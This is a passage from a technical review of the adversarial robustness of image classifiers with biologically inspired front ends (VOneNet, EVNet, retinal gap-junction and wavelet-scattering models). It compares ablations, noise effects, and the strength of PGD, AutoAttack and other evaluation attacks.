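The averages suggest that the table's budgets are correct. VOneResNet50's mean of 26.1% over twelve attacks implies a total of about 313 points, of which 303 came from the six smaller budgets and only about 10 from the six larger ones. The network scored 42.3% at an L2 budget of 0.6, so it would very probably have kept more than 10% at 1.2, only twice that budget. The L2 budgets in the table also rise fourfold each time, like those for the other two norms.

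| Norm | Budget | ResNet50 (%) | VOneResNet50 (%) | EVResNet50 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 1/1020 | 23.4 | 62.6 | 62.7 |
| L∞ | 1/255 | 0.4 | 30.4 | 38.8 |
| L∞ | 4/255 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| L2 | 0.15 | 37.2 | 66.2 | 65.1 |
| L2 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 42.3 | 48.0 |
| L1 | 40 | 33.6 | 64.5 | 64.0 |
| L1 | 160 | 1.7 | 37.3 | 44.5 |

The EVNet has no advantage over the VOneNet at the smallest budgets, but it leads by 6 to 8 points at budgets four times as large. At 4/255, the usual test on ImageNet, the accuracy of both is close to zero. The best adversarially trained network that Reznik and colleagues tested scored 62% at that budget, though it was a stronger network to begin with.

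Piper and colleagues computed gradients through both front-end stages and averaged ten noisy passes at each step. These attacks may not be strong enough for such networks, and a stronger attack could only lower these figures. The EVNet also did not have this lead in an earlier version of the work, where EVResNet50 was more accurate on clean images (71.7%) but VOneResNet50 was more accurate under attack. Both the attack settings and the model's V1 scores changed between versions, so the reversal has no single obvious cause.

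### Adversarial training and PRIME

An adversarially trained ResNet50 averaged 31.3% over the twelve attacks, 3 points more than the EVNet. Its lead probably comes from the six attacks with larger budgets. On the six with smaller budgets, the adversarially trained network that Dapello and colleagues tested in 2020 scored 52.3%, slightly less than the EVNet's 53.8%. If the network in the 2025 comparison also scored 52.3% on those six, it averaged about 10% on the six with larger budgets, where the EVNet averaged less than 3%.

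The data augmentation method PRIME, which randomly alters training images in a very wide range of ways while keeping the object recognisable, raised ResNet50's accuracy on corrupted images from 38.8% to 52.6%. That is a gain of 13.8 points, compared with 3.1 for the EVNet. Some of PRIME's gain may come from longer training, since the networks with PRIME had 50 extra passes through the training images beyond the usual 50.

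An EVNet trained with PRIME scored 6.2 points higher on the combined measure than PRIME alone. The same front end added 9.3 points without PRIME, so about two thirds of its benefit remains. The two improvements therefore partly overlap, though Piper and colleagues describe them as additive. The combined measure can't show which kind of robustness improved. Without PRIME, the front end added 20 points on attacks, which alone would raise a three-part average by 6.7. An engineer who cares only about fog and blur would want the separate figures for corruptions, and would probably start with PRIME.

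### Other back-ends

Piper and colleagues also attached the front end to EfficientNet-B0, whose designers tuned its architecture closely to ordinary ImageNet pictures, and to CORnet-Z, a small network modelled on the brain's visual areas. The results here cover only the six smaller attacks.

| Network | Clean (%) | Six attacks (%) | Corruptions (%) | Domain shifts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 68.1 | 20.9 | 30.3 | 28.9 |
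| with the EVNet front end | 61.4 | 45.6 | 34.1 | 33.5 |
| CORnet-Z | 53.2 | 17.6 | 18.0 | 19.5 |
| with the EVNet front end | 44.7 | 31.1 | 21.3 | 21.1 |

EfficientNet-B0 and CORnet-Z also become more robust, but they lose more accuracy on clean images than ResNet50 does. EfficientNet-B0 loses 6.7 points and CORnet-Z loses 8.5, almost a sixth of its clean accuracy, compared with 5.0 for ResNet50. Piper and colleagues suggest that EfficientNet-B0 is too specialised to adapt to altered input and that CORnet-Z has too little spare capacity. Both explanations are reasonable, but no experiment supports either one.

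All three back-ends are convolutional networks, so the results don't show how the front end would affect vision transformers, a widely used alternative that splits a picture into patches and relates every patch to every other. A transformer's later layers don't slide small learned filters across the image, so it might make less use of the filtered maps the front end supplies, or it might benefit more from them.

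Medical images would be another test. The Champalimaud Foundation's *Building an AI that “sees” like we do* (2025) describes a project in its breast cancer programme to find out whether EVNets cope better with scans from different manufacturers' machines. Piper and colleagues released their trained networks in October 2025, so other groups can run their own tests.

### Removing the V1 model

Piper and colleagues made seven variants of EVResNet50. Six each leave out one part, and the seventh adds a direct connection from the LGN stage to the trained layers. They trained each variant twice and tested it on the six smaller attacks. The last column is the mean of the results for attacks, corruptions and domain shifts.

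| Network | Attacks (%) | Corruptions (%) | Domain shifts (%) | Clean (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVResNet50 | 53.8 | 41.9 | 38.1 | 70.4 | 44.6 |
| without the VOneBlock | 51.8 | 42.7 | 38.2 | 71.6 | 44.3 |
| without LGN noise | 48.5 | 41.9 | 37.4 | 72.6 | 42.6 |
| without P cells | 46.7 | 34.9 | 33.6 | 60.7 | 38.4 |
| without M cells | 54.0 | 42.1 | 38.2 | 70.3 | 44.8 |
| without light adaptation | 55.1 | 40.4 | 37.4 | 69.8 | 44.3 |
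| without contrast normalisation | 53.3 | 41.7 | 38.0 | 70.7 | 44.3 |
| with a direct LGN connection | 53.9 | 42.1 | 38.3 | 70.7 | 44.8 |
| VOneResNet50 | 50.5 | 40.4 | 37.1 | 72.9 | 42.7 |
| ResNet50 | 16.4 | 38.8 | 33.4 | 75.4 | 29.5 |

Removing the entire V1 model (the VOneBlock), with its 512 channels of sampled V1 neurons, lowers the overall score by only 0.3 points. The network without it is the most accurate variant on corrupted images, and it recovers 1.2 points on clean ones. The VOneBlock does improve accuracy under adversarial attack, by 2 points on average and by 3 to 4.5 points at the larger attack budgets.

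The V1 model looked much more useful when it was the only front end. VOneResNet50 scores 13 points higher than ResNet50, and the retina and LGN alone score nearly 15 points higher. If the two stages worked in different ways, the full EVNet should gain something like 28 points, but it gains only 15. The stages largely substitute for each other, so the robustness most likely comes from something they share. Both filter the image with fixed weights and add noise before the first learned layer. Orientation tuning and complex cells can't be the shared source, because the SubcorticalBlock has neither.

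The ablation doesn't rule out that oriented filters are useful, because the first learned layer behind the SubcorticalBlock may develop Gabor-like filters of its own, as the first layer of ordinary networks does. It does show that the filters don't have to be fixed, or have the preferences of macaque neurons, for the network to reach almost the same score.

In 2025, a network with a biological front end but no V1 model did better on corruptions than the VOneNet, by 2.3 points. This seems to conflict with the conclusion of Barbulescu and colleagues that matching V1's neuronal representations is necessary for robustness to corruptions. Their 2023 experiment did not include such a network. Two of the three researchers behind that study also built the EVNet.

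### LGN noise

The noise in the LGN stage explains the EVNet's advantage under attack. When Piper and colleagues removed this noise and increased the V1 noise to keep the total variance the same, accuracy under attack fell by 5.3 points, to slightly below the VOneNet's. The stage at which noise is added evidently matters, as well as the amount.

A short calculation suggests why. Before the V1 stage's nonlinear step, each Gabor filter computes a weighted sum of LGN responses. If LGN response $k$ has independent noise with variance $\sigma_k^2$, the noise that reaches V1 neurons $i$ and $j$ has the covariance

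$$\operatorname{Cov}(i,j)=\sum_k w_{ik}\,w_{jk}\,\sigma_k^2$$

This is far from zero whenever the two filters overlap and have similar weights. Similar neurons therefore receive much the same noise, and averaging their responses does not remove it. Noise that enters after the V1 stage is independent from neuron to neuron, so the trained layers can remove much of it by averaging across 512 channels. Noise of the same variance is harder to remove when it comes from the LGN, which would explain both the better protection and the loss of 2.2 points on clean images. Noise from the LGN would also have some of the correlation found in the real V1. Piper and colleagues did not test this explanation.

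The later layers also come to depend on the noise they receive in training. Averaging the network's final scores over several passes improved accuracy slightly on clean, corrupted and restyled images. When Piper and colleagues instead averaged the responses just after the VOneBlock, which removes much of the noise before it reaches the later layers, accuracy mostly fell.

Every variant had noise in at least one of the two stages, so the experiments do not show how much of the EVNet's robustness would remain with the biological filters alone.

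### Similarity to V1 among the variants

The variants provide another test of whether a network that resembles V1 more closely is more robust. Piper and colleagues found that V1 explained variance was slightly lower for the EVNet (36.4%) than for the VOneNet (37.5%). They also compared 22 properties of the models' V1 neurons, such as receptive-field size, with published measurements from monkeys. The EVNet matched these measurements clearly better than the VOneNet did, mainly because its neurons respond less when a pattern extends far beyond their receptive field.

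Another measure was shape bias. When a picture combines the shape of a cat with the texture of an elephant, people usually answer "cat", while ordinary networks usually answer "elephant". Shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that fit either the shape or the texture.

| Network | V1 property score | Shape bias (%) | Overall robustness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.637 | 18.8 | 29.5 |
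| VOneResNet50 | 0.754 | 31.6 | 42.7 |
| EVResNet50 | 0.826 | 48.9 | 44.6 |
| without M cells | 0.763 | 49.9 | 44.8 |
| without contrast normalisation | 0.768 | 48.0 | 44.3 |
| without light adaptation | 0.826 | 70.0 | 44.3 |
| without P cells | 0.845 | 77.8 | 38.4 |

Across all seven rows, resemblance to primate vision and robustness do not consistently go together, although they appear to in the first three. Removing the M cells or the contrast normalisation eliminates most of the improvement in the V1 score but leaves robustness unchanged. The network without P cells has the best V1 score, by far the strongest shape bias, and the lowest robustness of all the EVNet variants. Its high resemblance scores clearly did not prevent poor accuracy, which is unsurprising in a network that has only one input channel and receives no colour information.

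### Gap junctions in the retina

Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, modelled a different part of the retina. Gap junctions are electrical connections through which neighbouring light receptors share their signals. In the model, each pixel of a greyscale picture drives one receptor, whose voltage $V_i$ follows

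$$c_m\frac{dV_i}{dt}=-g_L\,(V_i-E_L)+\sum_j g_{\text{gap}}\,(V_j-V_i)+I_i$$

where $I_i$ is the current that the light produces, $c_m$ is the receptor's capacitance, $g_L$ and $E_L$ describe a leak that pulls the voltage back to rest, and $g_{\text{gap}}$ is the conductance of the junctions with the neighbours $j$. The sum pulls each voltage towards those around it, so the network of receptors blurs the picture. In a steady state the blur reaches about $\sqrt{g_{\text{gap}}/g_L}$ pixels, which is 1.9 for a junction conductance of 5 nanosiemens and the leak that Yue and colleagues used. They simulated 300 milliseconds for each picture and passed the peak voltages on to an ordinary network.

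The results on greyscale CIFAR-10 look very strong. Under PGD with an L∞ budget of 0.03, or nearly eight grey levels, a ResNet50 with the filter scored 47.5%. When Yue and colleagues also added random black and white pixels to the training images, it scored 83.1%, close to the roughly 89% that ordinary networks reached without an attack.

However, Yue and colleagues did not take the filter into account when they computed the attack. They calculated the harmful changes from the trained network alone, using unfiltered pictures, and then applied the filter, which blurred and rescaled each change before the network received it.

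They then rewrote the filter as a recurrent network of 600 steps, through which gradients can pass, and attacked the whole system. The attacks succeeded and the gain in robustness disappeared. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that gap junctions probably "mask the true gradient". They defend the filter by pointing out that the cortex sends no feedback signals to the retina, so a biological system has no gradient to exploit either. But anyone who knows the equation above can build the same differentiable copy, which their experiment shows is enough to defeat the filter.

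## Stronger and adaptive attacks on the V1 front end

The VOneNet's scores under PGD don't prove that it is robust, because PGD can miss image changes that would fool the network. Most of its robustness at the small budgets used in 2020 appears to be real, but almost none of it remains at the larger budgets that researchers normally use to compare defences.

### Checks at one grey level

Dapello and colleagues ran most of their extra checks at an L∞ budget of 1/255, where the network's noise interferes with the attack more than at the other five settings in their benchmark. Averaging each gradient over ten passes, instead of using a single pass, lowered VOneResNet50's accuracy from 36.4% to 30.3% at this budget and by less than 2 points at each of the others. They then strengthened the attack in several ways, mostly on a sample of 500 images:

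| Change to the attack | Problem it could expose | Result for VOneResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 128 noisy passes per gradient, with five step sizes | noise misleads the attacker | accuracy fell from 29.15% to 26.0% |
| Up to 1,000 steps instead of 64 | the search ends too early | accuracy fell by a further 0.5 points |
| 5 to 10 random starting points | the search gets stuck at a local maximum | no improvement |
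| Boundary attack, with the network's noise off | gradients near the photograph are uninformative | nearly the same accuracy as under PGD |
| Larger budgets | the attack fails at any size of change | accuracy fell to zero |

An ordinary ResNet50 scored 0.8% at 1/255, so VOneResNet50 was still about 25 points ahead under the stronger attacks. With 500 images the standard error is about 2 points, so chance can't account for the gap.

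The most direct test of the noise averaged 128 passes, which reduces the random error in the gradient to less than a third of its size with ten passes. Accuracy fell by only 3 points, whereas it should have collapsed if misleading gradients had been the network's main protection. With the most effective step size, averaging more than 16 passes made little further difference. The 1,000-step attack averaged 16 passes at every step, for a total of 16,000 gradient computations per image, 25 times as many as in the benchmark.

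The boundary attack starts from an image that the network already gets wrong (here, one that PGD had found with a budget of 8/255) and works back towards the original photograph, so it does not rely on the gradients around the photograph as PGD does. If the gradients were misleading only near the photograph, the boundary attack should have found smaller harmful changes than PGD did, but it found almost none.

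Dapello and colleagues had to turn off the noise for the boundary attack, because noise shifts the border between categories on every forward pass. The attack therefore tests only the robustness that remains without noise at test time, which is more than half of the gain over ResNet50. The evidence for the rest comes from PGD with averaged gradients.

A drop of 3 points hardly affects the comparison with an ordinary network but matters a little for the comparison with adversarial training. VOneResNet50 was 1.2 points behind the adversarially trained network in the 2020 benchmark. More averaging would probably widen that gap slightly, because the adversarially trained network has no noise to average away.

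### Repeat tests

Piper and colleagues repeated several of these checks in 2025 on both VOneResNet50 and EVResNet50. EVResNet50 needed its own tests because it adds noise at two stages instead of one. On 500 images at 1/255, increasing the number of passes per gradient from 10 to 64 lowered the accuracy of both networks only slightly. Adding more PGD steps stopped strengthening the attack after about 32. Both networks scored 0.0% at the largest budgets, including 16/255, so neither shows the warning sign of accuracy that stays above zero however large the perturbation.

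Tiago Marques worked on both the VOneNet and the EVNet, so these repeats are not independent. In an outside test, *Empirical Advocacy of Bio-inspired Models for Robust Image Recognition*, Machiraju, Choung and colleagues (2022) attacked four biologically inspired networks, including a VOneNet on ImageNet, with Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size during the attack. They also adapted the attacks to the networks, following recommendations from Athalye and colleagues. This lowered accuracy by at least 3 points from the published figures, most clearly for a network with feedback connections. At budgets up to 1/255, the biologically inspired networks remained comparable to adversarially trained ones.

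Their results on corrupted images are less favourable to the VOneNet. It scored 38.2% on ImageNet-C and the ordinary network 38.1%, a gain of only 0.1 points, compared with the 1.2 points that Dapello and colleagues measured.

*Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks* (2023) also uses Auto-PGD to compare the VOneBlock with R-Blur, a front end that imitates the loss of detail away from the centre of gaze. R-Blur was more accurate at every L2 and L∞ budget tested. The V1 model's robustness to small perturbations may be real, but other biologically inspired front ends can exceed it.

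### Accuracy at standard budgets

In the 2020 results, an ordinary ResNet50's accuracy is already close to zero at 1/255, so even if VOneResNet50 withstands changes four times as large, its accuracy should be close to zero at 4/255, where Piper and colleagues measured 1.2%. Machiraju and colleagues also found that biologically inspired networks fell well short of adversarially trained ones at 4/255 and 8/255. The V1 front end can therefore provide real protection against tiny changes but almost none against the larger ones that other defences have to withstand.

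Su and Kempe tested the VOneBlock on CIFAR-10 at the standard budget of 8/255. Their ordinary network had three convolutional layers with 64 channels each, and they replaced the first with the VOneBlock. They ran PGD for 20 steps of 2/255, averaging each gradient over ten passes, and also ran the version of AutoAttack for randomized networks. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the second column of results comes from a single large step along the gradient.

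| Network | Clean | One large step | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOneBlock with V1 noise | 58.7 | 18.1 | 9.5 | 27.6 |
| VOneBlock with the same noise on every unit (standard deviation 0.35) | 63.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 7.2 |
| VOneBlock without noise | 64.4 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training | 58.1 | 33.9 | 31.5 | 26.2 |

Under PGD, the VOneBlock network keeps about a sixth of its clean accuracy, while the adversarially trained network keeps more than half. The two are almost equally accurate on clean images, so a difference in general ability can't explain the gap. Random guessing would score 10%, slightly more than the VOneBlock network. Su and Kempe still regard its robustness as real, if slight, because an ordinary network of this kind scores zero.

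The 9.5% figure is probably an imprecise measure of what the VOneBlock can do, partly because the network is small. Its clean accuracy of 58.7% is far below the roughly 93% of the best robust CIFAR-10 networks, and a stronger back-end might make better use of the V1 responses. But a small network also limits adversarial training. RobustBench lists a five-layer network, trained for provable robustness, at 32.6% under AutoAttack, so Su and Kempe's 26.2% for adversarial training is not unusual for a network of about this size.

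The pictures are a more serious problem, because the VOneBlock's filters don't fit them well. Su and Kempe used the block's default settings and don't say how many degrees of the visual field they assumed for a picture 32 pixels wide. Either obvious choice causes trouble:

- At the 2020 resolution of 28 pixels per degree, the picture spans only 1.1 degrees, and each 25-pixel filter covers more than three quarters of its width.
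- If the picture spans the default 8 degrees, it has 4 pixels per degree and can't represent stripes finer than 2 cycles per degree, although the block has filters up to 5.6.

The noise on CIFAR-10 may also be stronger or weaker than V1's. Su and Kempe used the published code's values for the two constants that set the noise strength, but the right values depend on how strongly the images drive the filters. Piper and colleagues, by contrast, recalculated the scaling for each of their networks.

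These weaknesses make the size of the gap uncertain, but probably not its direction. In the ImageNet tests, which used large images and ResNet50, the VOneNet's accuracy also fell almost to zero at the standard budget.

### Why AutoAttack left more accuracy than PGD

In Su and Kempe's table, the noisy V1 network kept 27.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, almost three times its accuracy under PGD. This looks wrong because AutoAttack is supposed to be the stronger test. Its version for random networks averages 20 passes per gradient instead of 10, and its main component, Auto-PGD, normally takes 100 steps instead of 20. Someone who looked only at the AutoAttack column would conclude that the VOneBlock slightly outperforms adversarial training.

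The lower figure is the safer one to use. Let $p(x+\delta)$ be the probability, over the network's noise, that it labels the altered image correctly. Its robustness on that image is the lowest probability that any change within the budget can produce:

$$\rho(x)=\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}p(x+\delta)\;\le\;p(x+\hat\delta)$$

Here $\hat\delta$ is the change that a particular attack found. Every attack gives an upper limit on robustness, and the lowest limit is closest to the true value. If PGD reduces accuracy to 9.5%, a second attack that does less damage can't raise that limit. Su and Kempe therefore describe the V1 network's robustness as about 10%, although they don't explain the discrepancy.

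This reasoning assumes that the attack stayed within its budget, and attacks sometimes exceed it. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* corrects an earlier version in which a programming error made the attack's changes up to ten times too large. Su and Kempe's PGD shows no sign of such an error. Oversized changes should have badly damaged their adversarially trained network too, but it kept 31.5% accuracy under PGD, more than under AutoAttack.

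Results across their networks suggest that noise is the cause. AutoAttack left accuracy higher than PGD did in all six noisy versions of the VOneBlock, and in all eight noisy networks that they built with wavelets or random filters. In every network without noise, AutoAttack lowered accuracy at least as much as PGD did, as expected.

Noise can make an attack score too high or too low. Suppose a network labels an attacked image correctly on 70% of passes. Scoring such images on a single fresh pass gives the correct accuracy, 70%, on average. But AutoAttack runs its attacks one after another and removes an image once an attack succeeds. If the network has to be right on two separate passes, only 49% of such images remain, even if the second attack is no better than the first. This bias lowers AutoAttack's score, so it can't explain why the score was too high.

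A better explanation is that noise disrupts the search. Auto-PGD tracks the loss, keeps the best point so far, and halves its step size if the loss stops rising. On a noisy network, a mediocre point may have a high loss on one pass by luck. Better points found later may then appear worse, so the attack may return to the lucky point and shorten its steps too early. Ordinary PGD takes fixed-size steps along the averaged gradient without checking whether the loss has risen, so a lucky pass has less influence. Su and Kempe did not test this explanation.

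Plain PGD also lowered accuracy more than AutoAttack did in the evaluation of "Ensemble everything everywhere", a defence that classifies several noisy copies of a picture at different resolutions. The table shows the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255. From PGD onwards, each row adds to the attack above it.

| Attack | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 |
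| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0 |
| with changes computed on a simplified version of the network | 32.6 |
| with averaged gradients | 27.5 |
| with more averaging and a different loss | 11.3 |

*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* attributes PGD's advantage over AutoAttack to its many steps, which help average out the randomness. That can't be the reason in Su and Kempe's experiment, where PGD took only 20 steps.

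Randomness does not always defeat AutoAttack. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, attacked a classifier that chose at random among three adversarially trained networks with different architectures. Its accuracy was 64% under PGD without averaging but only 29% under AutoAttack. This randomness is much simpler than the VOneBlock's, which draws a separate random number for each of about 524,000 simulated neurons on a CIFAR-10 image.

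### A differentiable front end with misleading gradients

The VOneBlock's Gaussian noise allows an attacker to compute gradients back to the pixels, but those gradients may not be useful for an attack. Boytsov and colleagues used another kind of front end to show how large the gap between computable and useful gradients can be.

They placed a small image-denoising network in front of a trained classifier. They froze the classifier and trained only the front end on attacked images, with a very small learning rate and for at most one pass through the data. Every operation in the front end was differentiable, and it had a shortcut connection, which usually helps gradients pass through a network. They tested one such network alone and a group of three, with one chosen at random on every forward pass.

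The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255, with ResNet18 as the classifier. Square is the black-box attack in AutoAttack. It changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that raise the loss.

| Attack | One network (%) | Random choice among three (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 91 |
| PGD, 50 steps | 88 | 89 |
| AutoAttack's gradient attacks (followed by Square for the group of three) | 75 | 70 |
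| Square alone | 1 | 74 |
| Gradients computed as if the front end were absent | 0 | 3 |

The last row shows the adaptive attack. The front end hardly changes a picture, so an attacker can ignore it when computing the gradient and still find changes that fool the complete network. The most extreme result came from a group of classifiers that had already gone through adversarial training at 2/255. The group kept 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, well above anything on the public leaderboard, but only 18.2% when Boytsov and colleagues computed the changes on the classifiers alone.

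Square revealed the single network's weakness but not the random group's. Su and Kempe used the version of AutoAttack for random networks, which leaves out Square. Their 27.6% for the V1 network therefore comes from gradient attacks alone, although they describe AutoAttack as a mixture of white-box and black-box methods.

The accuracy of Boytsov and colleagues' front-end networks fell slowly as the attack budget grew, and it stayed above zero even when the attacker could change every pixel from black to white. VOneResNet50's accuracy instead falls quickly and reaches zero at 16/255, so masking as strong as the denoising front end's is unlikely. Milder masking could still add several points to the scores at small budgets, and a standard AutoAttack run might not reveal it.

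### Adversarially trained networks on RobustBench

RobustBench records the accuracy that each defence kept under AutoAttack and, if someone has found a stronger attack, the lower figure as well. These entries are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, as of April 2026:

| Defence | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Strongest known attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, highest-ranked network | 93.7 | 73.7 | 73.7 |
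| The same network with small variations in its features removed (MeanSparse) | 93.6 | 75.3 | 73.1 |
| Layers designed to settle into stable states (stable neural ODE) | 93.7 | 71.3 | 64.2 |
| Only the strongest responses in each layer kept (k-winners-take-all) | 79.3 | 18.5 | 7.4 |
| No defence | 94.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The best adversarially trained network scores far above the 9.5% that Su and Kempe measured for the VOneBlock, although much of the difference comes from its size and from 300 million synthetic training images. Its score has also held up against the attacks tried so far. The scores of older adversarially trained networks have broadly held up too. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, for which Athalye and colleagues measured 47% in 2018, still has 44% on the leaderboard.

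AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of the other three defences, each of which adds an unusual component to the architecture. The stable neural ODE lost 7 points when attackers computed the perturbations on the adversarially trained network it was built from. The k-winners-take-all network lost more than half of its score when attackers combined Auto-PGD with 30 restarts of Square.

In *Less is More?*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025) measured what each part of AutoAttack contributes. On three adversarially trained networks, the Square attack added almost nothing to the gradient attacks. On a fourth network, whose defence relied on masked gradients, it raised the share of successful attacks from about 76% to 86%. An evaluation can therefore omit Square for an ordinary adversarially trained network, but not for a new kind of front end.

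A standard VOneNet can't appear on RobustBench, which doesn't accept networks that use randomness. A version trained with noise and tested without it would qualify, and an attacker could use all of AutoAttack on it, including Square, without noise interfering.

### Attacks that remain to be tried

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a full AutoAttack evaluation of an EVNet, or of a VOneNet on ImageNet. The published tests of these networks also leave out attacks transferred from another network and attacks that don't use gradients.

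A transfer attack would be easy to run. It would compute harmful image changes on a VOneResNet50 with the noise off, then test them on the same network with the noise on. If they did more damage than changes computed directly on the noisy network, the noise must have been interfering with the direct attack. In the evaluation of "Ensemble everything everywhere", a similar attack using a simplified version of that paper's network caused the largest single drop in accuracy.

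Results from Square would be harder to interpret. Boytsov and colleagues also tested it on ordinary ResNet18 networks with no front end. Square reduced one network to 1% accuracy, but left 76% when the computer chose at random among three of them. PGD reduced accuracy to 2% in that same random setup. Square decides whether to keep each alteration by comparing the loss before and after, and randomness can reverse that comparison. Its failure against a noisy VOneNet would therefore be weak evidence of robustness, though a success would still show that the network is vulnerable.

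Preble and colleagues' experiments on small networks with internal noise illustrate the difficulty. Under Square, the advantage of correlated over independent noise was much smaller than under gradient attacks and appeared only at the largest budgets. More noise helped against medium and strong gradient attacks, but less noise could give better results under Square. Noise that works partly by misleading gradients would produce this pattern, but Square's trouble with randomness could also hide a real difference between the types of noise.

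An attacker could also treat the V1 noise as a constant when computing the gradient. The slope of the VOneBlock's noisy responses otherwise varies from draw to draw around an average of 1, and this method fixes it at 1. The gradient then omits how a change in the image affects the amount of noise, but it is steadier for the same number of passes. The later layers would still receive noisy responses, so this would complement averaging rather than replace it.

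Another test checks whether the attack is strong enough. An experimenter replaces the network's last layer with one trained so that every test image is guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby. If the attack fails on any of these images, it is too weak. The original attack on "Ensemble everything everywhere" succeeded on only 60% of them. For a VOneNet, the same test would show how often PGD with ten averaged gradients misses an adversarial example that exists.

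A guarantee of robustness would be stronger evidence than any number of failed attacks. *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks* includes one for R-Blur, based on a method that classifies many noisy copies of an image and calculates how much the image can change without changing the majority vote. The calculation requires pixel noise of constant strength. The VOneBlock adds its noise after a nonlinear step and makes it stronger for larger responses, so the standard guarantee doesn't apply to it.

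Adaptive attacks take skilled work, which may be one reason these tests are missing. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether AI agents can do this work. For each published defence, an agent has to produce altered versions of 1,000 images within the perturbation budget, with no limit on time, computation or failed attempts. The defences average 85.8% accuracy on the unchanged images, and the benchmark measures how far below that the agent can lower each one's accuracy. The weights of VOneNet and EVNet are public, so an agent could attack these models in the same way.

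## Replacement experiments: filters and noise that are not modelled on V1

According to the ablations, most of the VOneNet's robustness came from combining noise with fixed filters, but they did not show whether the filters and noise have to be modelled on V1. Su and Kempe tested this on CIFAR-10 by replacing the VOneBlock with a standard tool from signal processing, followed by plain Gaussian noise. Under PGD attacks at 8/255, the replacement kept about twice as much accuracy as the V1 model.

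### The wavelet scattering transform

A wavelet is a short wave that fades out at both ends. Bruna and Mallat (2012), in *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks*, use the Morlet wavelet, which is almost the same as a Gabor filter. It comes as a pair, a cosine version and a sine version of the same stripes. The transform has three kinds of output:

$$x*\phi,\qquad |x*\psi_1|*\phi,\qquad \big||x*\psi_1|*\psi_2\big|*\phi$$

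Here $x$ is the image, $\psi_1$ and $\psi_2$ are wavelets, and $\phi$ is a Gaussian blur. The first output is a blurred copy of the image. The second comes from filtering the image with a wavelet, combining the cosine and sine responses into a single strength, and blurring the result. This blur loses information about how the strength varies across the image, and the third output recovers some of it by applying a coarser wavelet to the strengths before the blur. For example, evenly striped fur and a few bold whiskers could have the same average strength but differ in the third output.

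*Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2020) describes the usual settings, which use eight angles and give 81 channels for each colour: one blurred copy, 16 from single wavelets and 64 from pairs. A colour picture therefore has 243 channels, at a quarter of its original width and height. Tramèr and Boneh wanted good features that need no training data, and a linear classifier on these channels reached 71% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

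The replacement uses no recordings from animals, but the transform still resembles V1. Its formula for the strength, $|x*\psi_1|$, is the same as the VOneBlock's formula for a complex cell, apart from a constant factor. The replacement therefore tests whether a network needs V1's measured distributions, simple cells and type of noise, but not whether it needs oriented filters.

Bruna and Mallat also prove that the transform never increases the distance between two images:

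$$\|S(x)-S(x')\|_2\le\|x-x'\|_2$$

The wavelets are scaled so that together they cannot amplify a difference between two inputs. Taking the strength of the responses cannot move them further apart, and neither can blurring. *Bayesian Scattering* (2026) describes the responses as stable to added noise and small deformations. But the guarantee covers only the front end, and the trained layers after it can amplify any difference that remains.

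### Scattering with noise against the V1 model

Su and Kempe put the transform in front of the same small network they had used with the VOneBlock, and added Gaussian noise of equal strength to every output. They used the software described in *Kymatio* (2018), which lets an attacker compute gradients through the transform, and ran the same PGD attack as on the VOneBlock.

| Front end | Noise | Clean (%) | PGD at 8/255 (%) | Share of clean accuracy kept (%) |
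|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOneBlock | V1 noise | 58.7 | 9.5 | 16 |
| Scattering | none | 76.4 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Scattering | uniform, standard deviation 0.10 | 56.3 | 20.7 | 37 |
| Scattering | uniform, 0.15 | 50.8 | 24.0 | 47 |
| Scattering | uniform, 0.20 | 46.1 | 24.8 | 54 |
| Scattering | uniform, 0.35 | 36.0 | 23.0 | 64 |
| Scattering | variance equal to the response | 58.6 | 4.1 | 7 |
| None (adversarial training) | none | 58.1 | 31.5 | 54 |

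The scattering network's best accuracy under attack is 24.8%, but at that noise level it classifies fewer than half of the clean pictures correctly. With more noise, accuracy falls on both clean and attacked pictures. The row with a standard deviation of 0.10 is a fairer comparison with the V1 model. There, the scattering network is 2.4 points less accurate than the V1 model on clean pictures but 11.3 points more accurate under attack. It is still well behind adversarial training, which is more accurate on both clean and attacked pictures.

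Without noise, the scattering network has the highest clean accuracy in the table but no robustness. The guarantee about distances is evidently not enough to make the network robust, and noise is as necessary here as it is for the VOneBlock.

These scores are upper limits, and as with the V1 network, an odd AutoAttack result suggests that the noise hinders some attacks. The comparison also puts the V1 model at a disadvantage, because the VOneBlock's default filters fit badly into images 32 pixels wide. Su and Kempe left other datasets and larger networks to future work. They also didn't test small perturbations, so the results don't show which front end is better against changes of one grey level, where the VOneNet helps most.

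The blur in the scattering transform might explain part of its advantage. There is some evidence that blurring can do as well as a V1 model. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023) compares a VOneNet built on AlexNet with an AlexNet that blurs before downsampling, which removes detail too fine for the coarser grid. The two were comparably robust to adversarial attacks on ImageNet.

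### How strong the noise was

Su and Kempe also replaced the Gabor filters with fixed random ones. With V1 noise, this network scored 68.3% on clean pictures and 0.07% under PGD. They concluded that noise alone is not enough. From their other results, it also looks as if V1-type noise suits Gabor filters and uniform noise suits wavelets. However, the noise was not equally disruptive in all these networks, as its cost in clean accuracy shows:

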